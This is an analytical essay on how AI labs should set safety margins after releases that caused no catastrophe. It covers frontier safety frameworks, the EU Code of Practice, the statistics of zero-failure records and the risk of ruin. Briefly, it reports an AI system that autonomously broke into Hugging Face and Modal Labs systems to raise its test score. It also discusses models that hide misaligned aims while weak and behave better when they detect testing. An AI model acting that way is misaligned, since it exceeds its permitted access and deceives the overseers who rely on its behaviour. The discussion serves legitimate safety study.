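# Should AI labs tighten or loosen their safety margins after releases that caused no catastrophe?

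## What choice does an AI lab face after releases that caused no catastrophe?

AI labs are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2019 they have released one stronger model after another, often despite warnings that the next one could do grave damage. Some of these models have contributed to harm, and criminals and state-linked groups have used them in cyberattacks. None has caused a *catastrophe*, meaning harm on the scale that the labs wrote their safety policies to prevent, such as mass deaths or lasting loss of control over AI.

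Each lab approaches its next release with a *clean record*, meaning that none of its past releases caused a catastrophe. The dispute is over how that record should affect the lab's *safety margin*, the gap it keeps between the risk it thinks a model poses and the risk it would accept. One can argue that years without disaster show the margins are wider than necessary, that this record shows very little, or even that a lab that has taken repeated risks without disaster should be more careful with the next one.

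Suppose, to use invented figures, that a lab would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance that a model leads to catastrophe, and its best estimate for its current model is 1 in 100,000. Its margin is a factor of ten, and it may well need all of it, because such an estimate could easily be wrong by that much. Real labs seldom give such numbers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with more than 100 contributing experts, notes that the labs' policies typically lack the explicit numerical risk limits found in aviation and nuclear power. Outsiders mostly have to infer a lab's margin from its conduct.

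### The release decision and its levers

A release decision is the choice of whether to let people outside the lab use a model, and on what terms. A lab that offers a model through its own online service can add filters later or shut the service down, but if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, it cannot get them back from people who have downloaded them. Within these limits, a lab can set its safety margin in four main ways.

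One is the *capability threshold*, the level of ability at which a model is dangerous enough to need stronger protection. Anthropic's 2025 policy set one such threshold at the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model with ordinary protections only if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The safety margin comes from requiring that distance and making the company prove it. *All the labs AI safety plans* (2025) recounts that Anthropic could not show that Claude Opus 4 was far enough below the threshold, so it treated the model as though it had crossed it and applied a stricter set of protections, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3).

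Anthropic's first safety policy set a safety margin called a "6x scaling buffer". Its tests were meant to give warning while a model was still about a sixfold increase in effective training compute short of the danger level. In an October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence.

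*Safeguards* are the protections around a model once it is in use. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes filters that catch queries on risky topics, such as some in cybersecurity, and pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic tuned the filters conservatively, so they would sometimes stop harmless requests too. It reported that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The margin here is the harmless requests that the filters stop.

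A lab can also *limit access* to a model. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some of the filters lifted, and Anthropic offered it at first only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. An earlier preview had gone to about 150 organisations, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026).

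The most direct way for a lab to widen its safety margin is to delay its next model. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had put off pretraining (the initial large-scale phase of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, or how reliably it acts as its makers intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei writes that no incident prompted the delay. This makes it an unusually clear case of a lab widening its margin without a bad event of its own. Amodei also calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which suggests how much ground a lab can lose by waiting.

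### How frontier safety frameworks work

Labs set out most of these arrangements in a *frontier safety framework*, a published policy on how the lab tests for dangerous capabilities and what it does when it finds them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP), that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve frameworks by March 2025.

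In outline, the lab works out how a model could lead to disaster, for example by guiding a novice through making a pathogen. It sets a threshold based on the capabilities the model would need for that to happen, then tests each notably stronger model. Anthropic includes versions without the usual safety training in these tests because it assumes a thief could remove that training. If the results come close to the threshold, the lab has to put the matching safeguards in place, check the remaining risk, and get approval from senior people before it goes ahead.

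The choice centers on the *if-then commitment*, a promise that if a model reaches a stated capability, the lab will have stated safeguards in place or stop work. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, if tests find that a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy weapons of mass destruction, the developer adds security measures, limits on deployment and real-time monitoring. In 2025 several labs could not rule out that new models had reached such a capability, so they applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

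These conditional promises depend on what the new model can do, not on how earlier releases turned out. A clean record can still affect them, because labs revise their frameworks, and a lab that has seen no disaster may decide that its old thresholds were too strict. All twelve of the policies that METR compared provide for updates, whereas eight set conditions for halting deployment and seven for halting development. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's judgement that a risk was acceptable.

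### What the EU's Code of Practice requires of a margin

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives a fuller account of what a safety margin should cover, in Measure 4.1 of its safety and security chapter. The European Commission released the code on 10 July 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the code is a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter is online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

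Signatories must define criteria for acceptable risk and apply them "incorporating a safety margin". The margin must be appropriate for the risk and allow for limitations, changes and uncertainties in three areas. The danger may grow, for instance because the model becomes more capable after the assessment. The assessment may be wrong, for instance because tests fail to draw out everything the model can do; the chapter also cites the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". The safeguards may fail because someone circumvents or disables them. The chapter doesn't specify a figure for the margin, but signatories may proceed only if they find the risks acceptable with the margin included. They must also give the EU's AI Office details of the margins and of the conditions under which their reasoning would no longer hold.

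The phrase about historical accuracy brings a lab's past into the calculation. The lab must consider whether its earlier judgements were right, which is a harder test than whether it has a clean record. Suppose it put the chance of disaster from a release at 1 in 100,000 when the true figure was 1 in 100. The release would most likely have caused no disaster, even though the lab's estimate was too low by a factor of a thousand.

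Another passage, in an appendix, comes closer to giving credit for past releases. Signatories may reduce some of their duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which can be one they put on the market before the Code existed. Apart from minor increases, the new model must score no higher than the old one on tests of general and dangerous abilities, and the lab must not foresee any materially different way for things to go wrong. Even this comparison needs a "sufficiently wide safety margin". In effect, a lab may rely on its good experience with an old model when it releases one that is no more dangerous, but not when it releases a significantly stronger one, which is the kind of model whose margin is in dispute.

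### Catastrophes, incidents and near misses

An *incident* is an event in which something went wrong and did damage short of catastrophe. Under the Code, for example, signatories must report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, deaths within ten days, and serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights within fifteen days. A lab could report several of these in one year and still have a clean record in the sense used here. By comparison, OpenAI's 2025 framework counts harm as severe only if it involves thousands of deaths or very large economic loss.

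A *near miss* is an event that did little or no lasting harm but could have done much more with worse luck or in different circumstances. The Code's glossary defines it more narrowly, as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. The wider definition is more useful for thinking about catastrophe because it allows an event to be both an incident and a near miss. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an AI system, acting autonomously to score higher on a cybersecurity test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and of the cloud firm Modal Labs. The break-in was an incident, but whether it was also a near miss for something far worse depends on what the system could have done in slightly different circumstances, and people who agree on the facts of the case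 can disagree about that.

### Loosen, hold or tighten

With a clean record behind it, a lab can loosen its margin, hold it or tighten it.

Loosening might mean filters that stop fewer requests, a wider circle of users or a higher threshold. The case for it is serious. Anthropic credits its strongest models with helping defenders secure critical software and speeding up the development of new therapies, and every blocked request or month of delay holds back some of that work. A lab may loosen because it thinks it overestimated the risk, or because it is willing to tolerate more risk. A clean record can support only the first reason, because it has no bearing on how much risk is tolerable.

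Because models keep getting stronger, a lab that leaves its safeguards unchanged will probably see its safety margin shrink. The lab has to improve its protections about as fast as its models improve to hold the margin constant, and faster than that to tighten it.

Someone who distrusts clean records may favour either of two rules. Under the *weak asymmetric rule*, a lab tightens its margins as soon as a bad outcome occurs, but does not loosen them merely because no catastrophe has occurred. It can still loosen them on stronger evidence, such as a safeguard that has withstood determined attack. Without that exception, margins could only grow. The Code leans toward this rule. It includes serious incidents and near misses among its grounds for reopening a risk assessment, and does not entitle a lab to lighter treatment because of a quiet period alone.

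The *strong asymmetric rule* goes further and makes having survived earlier risks itself a reason to tighten margins.

The weak and strong rules need different arguments. The weak rule assumes that a clean record is poor evidence of safety. One incident can expose an unknown fault, but a year without incidents is what one would expect from a safe model and, most of the time, from a dangerous one too. Someone could answer this argument by showing that a clean record is good evidence. The strong rule needs more support, because on most ordinary ways of learning from experience, a release that goes well lowers the estimated risk a little or leaves it unchanged. Its defender needs a further reason to tighten margins, perhaps that success makes organisations careless, or that the lab and the world now have more to lose. The greater strength of the next model is a good reason for caution, but it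 doesn't support the strong rule because it would apply equally to a new lab with no record.

The question has no established name, though "asymmetric conservatism" would describe both rules well enough. The arguments come from several fields that rarely engage with each other. Statisticians have worked out how much a run without failures can prove. Economists ask whether *expected value*, the average of possible outcomes weighted by their probability, is a sound guide when one outcome is *ruin*, a permanent loss that also rules out all later gains. Safety engineers have studied when experience justifies a thinner margin and how organisations miss warnings. AI policy specialists debate what labs should promise and whether a lab can keep its promises if its rivals make none.

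### Warnings and releases, 2019 to December 2026

No release had caused a catastrophe by early December 2026, where these dates stop.

- February 2019: OpenAI withholds the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then releases it in stages by November.
- June 2020: OpenAI offers the much larger GPT-3 through a controlled online service.
- November 2022: OpenAI opens ChatGPT to the public.
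- March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4, and an open letter calls for a six-month pause in training anything stronger.
- May 2023: The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sign a statement that makes reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.
- September 2023: Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy.
- May 2024: Sixteen companies agree at the AI Seoul Summit to publish frameworks of their own.
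- May 2025: Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections.
- July 2025: The European Commission releases the Code of Practice.
- February 2026: Anthropic (2026) announces the third version of its RSP.
- April 2026: Anthropic begins to give selected organisations a preview of Mythos.
- June 2026: Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public.
- June 2026: Anthropic warns that AI could soon improve itself and floats a global mechanism for slowing down; a critic tells Scientific American that he doubts the call is genuine.
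- 1 July 2026: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 return after US export controls, with a new filter, as Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports.
- July 2026: After the Hugging Face breach OpenAI pauses model training, and some of its researchers sign a petition for a slower pace.
- Early September 2026: Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, tells Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns at the labs are a good first step but too ad hoc.
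- September 2026: Amodei calls for a slowdown in an essay, the forerunner of the one that Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, covers.
- 9 November 2026: Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 to all users and lets organisations apply for Mythos 5.2, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) sets out.
- 30 November 2026: Amodei announces that Anthropic has delayed the pretraining of its next model until January.

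## How much does a clean record show about the next release?

### If every release carried the same risk

The arithmetic is easiest if every release has the same unknown probability p of causing a catastrophe and the outcomes are independent, though hardly anyone would defend these assumptions for AI. Under them, the chance of n clean releases in a row is (1 − p)^n.

The usual 95% upper bound on p, the risk of catastrophe per release, is the value at which a run of n clean releases would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 30 clean releases the bound is about 9.5%, so by this standard they don't rule out a risk of nearly one in ten per release. NASA had flown the Space Shuttle 24 times without losing a crew before the Challenger disaster of 1986. For large n the bound is close to 3/n, so a lab that wanted to show a risk below 1 in 1,000 from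 its record alone would need about 3,000 clean releases. An industry that released 30 major models a year would take about a century to reach that number.

The oldest method for making a best guess of p, rather than finding an upper bound, is the rule of succession, from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. It starts by treating every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely before the first release. Each clean release makes the high values less plausible, and after n clean releases the weight on each value is proportional to (1 − p)^n. The best guess is the average of p under those weights, which is 1/(n + 2), or about 3.1% after 30 clean releases.

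Before any releases, though, Laplace's rule puts the chance of catastrophe at 1/2, and nobody thought the first chatbot had an even chance of causing mass deaths. Suppose a lab instead starts with an estimate of 1 in 1,000, held about as firmly as if it had watched 1,000 earlier releases and seen one go wrong. After 30 clean releases, its estimate falls only to 1 in 1,030, which still comes almost entirely from what the lab believed beforehand.

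A wrong risk estimate is also hard to detect from a short record. Suppose the same lab puts the risk of each release at 1 in 100,000, while a sceptic thinks 1 in 100 is equally likely. If the lab is right, the chance of 30 clean releases is 99.97%. If the true risk is 1 in 100, the chance is still 74%. After 30 clean releases, the sceptic's confidence in the lab's figure should have risen only from 50% to about 57%.

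One could count uses instead of releases. If people have used a model a billion times without a catastrophe, the same formula bounds the risk per use at about 3 in a billion. This is reasonable when each use carries its own small chance of harm and the model stays the same, but it works less well when the danger depends on the model's abilities. If a model can't guide a novice through making a pathogen, a billion harmless conversations with it are very little evidence about the safety of a successor that can.

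### How engineers reason from zero failures

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation examined how much a clean record can show about the safety of self-driving cars. The death rate on American roads was about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars did no worse, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, running day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need about twelve and a half years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

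Software engineers face a harder version of the problem when they assess a nuclear plant's shutdown system, which must fail far more rarely than a car crashes. Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini and Peter Bishop, of City University in London, were among those who developed *conservative Bayesian inference* for this problem. A Bayesian method starts from a *prior*, a spread of probability over the possible failure rates, and updates it on the evidence. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) explains why the inference has to be conservative. In practice, engineers testing a very reliable system will only collect data free of catastrophic failures. That data should raise their confidence, but it contains no failures they could use to check the shape of their prior.

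In conservative Bayesian inference, engineers state only the beliefs they can defend, such as "90% sure that the failure rate is below a certain figure". Countless priors fit a statement like that. As *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes it, the method uses whichever of them gives the most pessimistic result for the claim at issue.

In an invented AI example, a lab is 90% sure that its risk per release is at most 1 in 10,000, and it wants to claim that the risk is no more than 1 in 1,000. The most pessimistic prior assigns 90% probability to a risk of exactly 1 in 10,000 and 10% to a risk just above 1 in 1,000, which is the hardest risk above the claimed limit for a clean record to rule out. Thirty clean releases then raise the lab's confidence in its claim from 90% to 90.2%. Reaching 95% would take about 830 releases. If the lab wants to claim only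 that the risk is no more than 1 in 10, thirty releases raise its confidence from 90% to 99.5%. A short clean record is strong evidence against a very large risk but almost no evidence against a small one, and even a small risk matters when it is a risk of mass deaths.

AI systems fail often, which gives them one statistical advantage over nuclear plants. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* extends the method, which previously covered only failure-free operation, to systems that have sometimes failed. A lab's record of smaller failures could likewise provide more information than the absence of a catastrophe alone, provided that small and large failures share some causes.

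Engineers also have to judge the safety of systems that change. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) summarises two approaches for self-driving cars. Bishop and colleagues proposed "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company starts with a small deployment, to limit the damage if the car is unsafe, and expands as safe driving accumulates. Other researchers worked out how much a car's safe operation before a software change can support claims about it afterwards. Their results assume there is some reason to believe that the change made the car safer.

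That assumption is hard to apply to AI. A car with a braking fault fixed does the same job as the old version, only better, whereas a stronger AI model has greater capabilities and may do things that no earlier model could. The EU's Code of Practice handles this difficulty by offering lighter duties only to models that are no more capable than their reference model.

### If danger starts at an unknown threshold

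Instead of assuming constant risk, we can assume that danger begins at some unknown threshold of capability. Capability is scored from 0 upwards, and each release is 10 points stronger than the last. Models below the threshold can't cause a catastrophe, and the first one to reach it does. This picture is crude because it ignores safeguards and luck, but it is close to the one behind the labs' own frameworks, which list capability thresholds.

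If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, the first release has a 10% chance of reaching it. If the labs reach 50 without a catastrophe, the threshold must lie in the remaining 50 points. The next step covers 10 of them, so its risk is 20%. At 80, only 20 points remain, and the risk is 50%. In general, the next step from level x has a risk of 10/(100 − x), which rises with each success because the range that could contain the threshold shrinks.

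This result depends on the assumption that the threshold lies below 100. If the threshold instead follows an exponential distribution, the chance that it lies still further ahead shrinks by the same proportion with every step, so the risk stays at 10% per step. Radioactive atoms behave this way, since one that has lasted a million years is no more likely to decay soon than a new one. A third possibility is a heavy-tailed distribution, which puts a lot of probability on thresholds very far away. If the chance that the threshold lies beyond x is 90/(90 + x), for instance, the risk is again 10% at the first step but falls with each later one. Surviving to a high level is then a sign that the threshold is probably far away.

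| Level reached without catastrophe | Next step's risk: uniform threshold | Exponential | Heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 50 | 20% | 10% | 6.7% |
| 80 | 50% | 10% | 5.6% |

Three people with these three views could agree on all the facts and on the risk of the first release, and still draw different lessons from the same record. The first would want wider margins at each step, the second the same margins, and the third narrower ones, because whether the estimated risk of the next step goes up or down depends on the prior.

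The record provides some evidence about which prior is right, because reaching 80 safely is more likely under some priors than others. The chance is 20% with the uniform prior, 43% with the exponential and 53% with the heavy-tailed one. Someone who started by giving the three equal weight should lean toward the heavy-tailed prior once the labs reach 80. But their estimate of the risk from the next step still rises, from 10% at the start to about 15%, because the uniform prior now predicts a high enough risk to outweigh its reduced weight.

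The uniform case doesn't prove the strong asymmetric rule, under which having survived earlier risks is itself a reason to tighten. In that case, a clean record makes an AI model at level 60 look much safer, because the chance that the threshold lies at or below 60 falls from 60% before any releases to 20% after the labs have safely reached 50. Some algebra shows that, whatever the prior, survival can never make a given AI model look more dangerous in a threshold model of this kind. The risk rises from step to step because each release is at a higher level. A new lab that released a model at level 60 after its rivals had safely reached 50 would face the same 20%.

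For a lab's margin, the climb may matter more than the logic of the rule. If the threshold is uniformly distributed, a lab that wants to keep its risk at 10% per release has to either shorten its steps or improve its safeguards. The steps would have to shrink from 10 points at the start to 5 points at level 50 and 2 points at level 80. Improving safeguards, in this model, raises the threshold.

Someone who thinks that a sufficiently capable AI system could certainly take control from humans, and that such a system isn't far off, should use something like the uniform prior. The heavy-tailed prior better suits someone who thinks the danger may never arrive, or will arrive only at levels far beyond present models. The choice also depends on the scale used to measure capability. If the threshold is equally likely to fall in any tenfold increase of computing power, a lab that scales up tenfold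 each time is equally likely to cross it at each step, but a lab that adds a fixed amount each time is more likely to cross it in an early step than in a later one. There is no agreed scale for dangerous capability, so no prior is a neutral starting point.

### The drug dose and the cost of false alarms

In a December 2024 essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, also released as a podcast (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2024), Scott Alexander argued against the common view that people who warned about earlier models can be ignored now because they were wrong before. He imagines a patient who wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor advises against taking 100 mg because nobody knows whether it is safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The doctor warns against each higher dose, but the patient takes 250 mg and later 500 mg without harm and decides that the doctor is a fraud. The patient then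 takes 1,000 mg and dies.

Alexander argues that a warning of this kind isn't proved wrong just because no harm came this time. The doctor claimed only that 250 mg might kill, and that some dose would. In the threshold model, a lethal dose of the drug certainly exists, so each safe dose narrows the range where it can be.

People disagree about whether there is such a dose for AI. Several commenters on Astral Codex Ten objected that if an event might never happen, each occasion on which it could have happened and didn't should shift some belief toward "never". One gave the example of someone who is 99% sure that an event will happen, with equal chances on each of the next 1,000 days. One quiet day changes almost nothing, but after 990 quiet days that person should be at about 50:50 on whether it will ever happen. Another commenter imagined guessing a number between 1 and 100 by asking "higher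 or lower?" and still hearing "higher" at 99. Someone who had allowed a 0.1% chance that the number was outside the range should now put that chance at about 9%.

The objectors are right about this, but Alexander can agree with them and keep his conclusion. In the 1,000-day example, the chance that the event happens the next day is about 0.1% at the start and about 5% after 990 quiet days. That is a fiftyfold increase, even though the chance that the event will ever happen has halved. The threshold model shows the same pattern if it gives a 50% chance to there being no threshold and a 50% chance to one spread evenly from 0 to 100. By level 80, the chance that there is no threshold has risen to 83%, so the people who always dismissed the warnings look much more credible, but the risk of the next step has also risen, from 5% to 8.3%. A commenter pointed to a paper that describes the same effect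 in fruitless searches, such as waiting for a bus that may have been cancelled. The longer the wait, the lower the chance that the bus will ever come, but the higher the chance that it will come in the next few minutes.

How much credibility a forecaster should lose after a run of safe releases depends on what they predicted. Someone who gave a 10% chance of catastrophe at each of eight releases was implying a 43% chance that all eight would pass safely. Someone who gave 50% each time was implying a 0.4% chance, and should have lost most of their credibility by now. Most of the well-known warnings about AI are hard to score this way. Neither the open letter of March 2023 nor the statement on extinction two months later predicted that a particular model would cause a disaster, so the people who signed them can't be accused of having been wrong, but they can't claim credit for precise foresight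 either.

The objection still applies to a forecaster who would accept no evidence against their warning. One commenter asked how many doses the patient would have to survive before the doctor should admit that the drug was harmless. For lifespans, tables of death rates show the age at which survival becomes surprising. If Fidel Castro had reached 110, that would barely have suggested he was immortal, but reaching 150 would have. Another commenter replied that one could in principle write down a similar prior for AI, but that it isn't obvious whether its axis should be time, computing power or the amount of training data. A warning is more useful if its author states a range beyond which they would admit error.

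### Harm that has begun but not yet surfaced

All these calculations assume that a catastrophe happens as soon as it is triggered. The economists Matti Liski and François Salanié drop that assumption in their paper "Catastrophes, Delays, and Learning". In their model, society pushes some quantity, such as the stock of carbon in the atmosphere, to untried levels. Reaching a new level may trigger a catastrophe, which arrives only after a random delay. A past increase may therefore have already triggered a catastrophe that has not yet arrived, so the absence of one so far is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

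A clean record is weaker evidence of safety when a catastrophe could take years to surface. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that a release has a 10% chance of setting off a catastrophe, which would take two years on average to surface and be equally likely to do so in any month if it hadn't already. After six quiet months, the chance that the release set one off would still be about 8%. A lab that released a new model every six months would therefore count each release as a success while most of its risk remained, then add the risk of the next one.

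AI could cause delays like this in several ways. A thief may keep stolen model weights until they find a use for them. A model may leave a hidden flaw in software that nobody exploits for a year, or pass on a bad disposition to a successor it helps train. In 2026 some agent activity went unnoticed for weeks, so labs don't always know right away what their systems have done.

Because harm can appear long after a release, a lab has reason to wait before it treats the release as clean, and to prefer a few well-spaced releases to many quick ones. How long it should wait depends on the kind of harm. If a model is giving criminals useful help with cyberattacks, some sign of it should appear within weeks, but a biological weapon might take a year or more to make. Waiting lets the lab learn what a release has set off but doesn't necessarily let the lab stop it, so a wide margin against irreversible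 harm needs to be in place before the release.

### Can survivors trust their own record?

Humans will never find evidence in their own past of an event that wiped out humanity, however likely such events are. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this gap in the evidence the *anthropic shadow* in a 2010 paper of that name, and argued that it leads people to underestimate the risk of the worst disasters.

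An earlier toy model, in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), shows how this could happen with asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions. Suppose half of 1,000 planets suffer a huge disaster, and only one in ten of those goes on to have observers, while all the untouched planets do. That leaves 50 inhabited planets with a disaster in their past and 500 without. Inhabitants who estimate the risk from the share of inhabited planets that were hit would get 9%, when the true figure is 50%. The paper measures this error by an "anthropic overconfidence parameter", the true probability divided by the one that survivors infer, which here is 5.5. The error is larger for deadlier disasters.

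Applied to AI, the argument would be that a clean record proves nothing, because nobody could look back on a release that had killed everyone.

In "Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow" (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas argues against the idea of a selection bias. An older thought experiment, made well known by the philosopher John Leslie, helps show why one might reject that idea. Fifty expert marksmen fire at a prisoner, and they all miss. The prisoner could never have observed being hit, but it would still be strange to conclude nothing from surviving, since survival is far more likely if the marksmen meant to miss. Similarly, humanity was more likely to survive the past few years if AI releases carried a low risk of extinction than if they carried a high one, so survival is evidence for the low risk. Those who defend the idea of a selection bias reply that one should reason as somebody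 who was bound to exist. The dispute is then about how to treat one's own existence as evidence, and philosophers have not agreed on that.

Whether the shadow argument is right makes little difference to safety margins, because it applies only to events that leave no observers. OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is thousands of deaths, and a disaster on that scale would leave billions of witnesses, so a clean record is as informative about such disasters as any other record. For extinction, even the most extreme version of the argument implies only that the clean record is no evidence at all, and that a lab should use the risk estimate it would have made without it. That supports the weak asymmetric rule, because it removes a reason to loosen margins, but not the strong one, because a record that provides no evidence can't raise the estimate.

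### Good safeguards or weak models?

How much a clean record shows about the next model depends a good deal on why no catastrophe happened. The models may have been too weak to cause one, or they may have been capable of it but stopped by the labs' protections.

Labs with very different safeguards can have equally clean records if their past models were unlikely to be dangerous. Suppose each past model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being able to cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it. One lab's safeguards would fail half the time, and another's would fail 1 time in 100. The risk of each release is the chance that the model is dangerous multiplied by the chance that the safeguards fail. Over 30 releases, the first lab had a 98.5% chance of avoiding catastrophe and the second had a 99.97% chance, so a clean record would barely distinguish them. If both labs then released a model with a 50%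 chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, the risk would be 25% for the first lab and 0.5% for the second.

The best outside evidence on which explanation is right comes from METR, the nonprofit evaluator. Anthropic had judged that its models, as of July 2026, posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by acting on bad aims of their own. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right. Their main reason was that the models' capabilities were limited, and they put much less weight on the safeguards or on the training meant to give the models good aims. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic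 had left out of the public version also gave them a poorer view of its monitoring than the published evidence did.

The review was fairly light. It was based only on the internal version of Anthropic's report, and Anthropic could veto the review's publication. Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. If the veto had any effect, it probably made the review kinder, so its criticisms are easier to believe. If those criticisms are right, the labs are working to remove what has done most to keep the record clean.

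METR had earlier given Anthropic some credit for a quiet period when it reviewed Claude Opus 4.6, a model released in February 2026. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe arising from the model's own misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It added that it would have been less confident if the public had not been using the model for weeks "without major incidents or dramatic new capability demonstrations". This was a reasonable use of the record, because public use provided evidence about the same model that didn't depend on the tests. METR had doubts about those tests, since a model that can tell when it is being tested may behave better than usual. But the lack of dramatic demonstrations was again evidence of limited capability, so that part of the reassurance would not transfer to a stronger model.

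In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that experience with its earlier models makes it "unlikely" that the current ones have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It also cites its assessment of the current models, its analysis of how it trained them, and its experience with training processes that it designed to be adversarial. Among the limitations it lists is that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale". If they did, experience with earlier models would lose much of its value just when a lab most needed it. Anthropic considers its safeguards "likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm from a misalignment it knows about, but only "somewhat likely" to do so for a pervasive misalignment it has missed.

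A model can also cross a warning threshold without any visible incident, so someone who looks only for catastrophes would miss it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which concerns the danger of AI speeding up its own development, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had by then passed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had much more access to private data for this review than for the one on misalignment.

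Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) divides the history of AI into the time before any system could take control from humanity if it tried, and the time after. Engineers can study their mistakes and try again before that point, but a mistake after it may be final. Their methods must therefore work on the first system that is able to take over, even though they could only test them on systems that lacked that option, which is at least one difference that matters.

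This argument challenges the clean record in particular because even a badly aligned system could behave well while it was still weak. If it was clever enough to understand that a grab for power would fail, it would have reason to behave well and wait. A well-aligned system would behave well too. Good behaviour from weak systems is therefore about equally likely whether they are well or badly aligned, so no amount of it can show which they are.

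One reply is that only an unusually disciplined deceiver would behave this way. Earlier systems would presumably be worse at hiding their aims and at judging when they could win, so some should reveal their aims through small or badly timed attempts. If systems capable of such attempts had made none, that would be some evidence of safety. But the incidents of 2026 make it difficult to claim that AI has such a record, and METR's review of Opus 4.6 mentions low-severity misaligned behaviour that Anthropic's own assessment had missed.

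Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, made a different reply to Yudkowsky in a 2022 essay, "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer". He accepted that people have to get alignment right on the first attempt that really matters, but argued that they can learn useful things from earlier experiments and failures. For example, researchers can study deception in weak models, or build models with known bad aims and test whether their methods detect those aims. This seems right, and it narrows what the MIRI argument proves. Success with weaker systems can carry over if people understand why it happened and have reason to think the cause will still be present in the stronger system, but an uneventful release doesn't provide that understanding by itself.

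Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of loss-of-control risk nascent, "to put it generously". Labs report good scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on the tests. She thinks it is hard to put a confident bound on the risk even over the coming months, and the next release is often about that far away.

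## How does the risk of ruin add up over many releases?

A risk that seems tolerable for one release can become intolerable over a long series. If each release independently has a probability p of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in n releases is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Ruin also ends the series and wipes out the gains from every earlier release. For the same reason, a gambler who follows the Kelly criterion, which means staking the fraction of one's wealth that makes it grow fastest over many bets, never stakes everything on an uncertain bet.

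| Risk per release | After 10 releases | After 35 | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 51% | 64% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.4% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 0.02% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 2.0% |

### The Faust parameter

The 2% in the first row comes from *Should GPT exist?*, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in February 2023 while working on safety at OpenAI. He defined a person's *Faust parameter* as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He wrote that his own "might be as high as 0.02".

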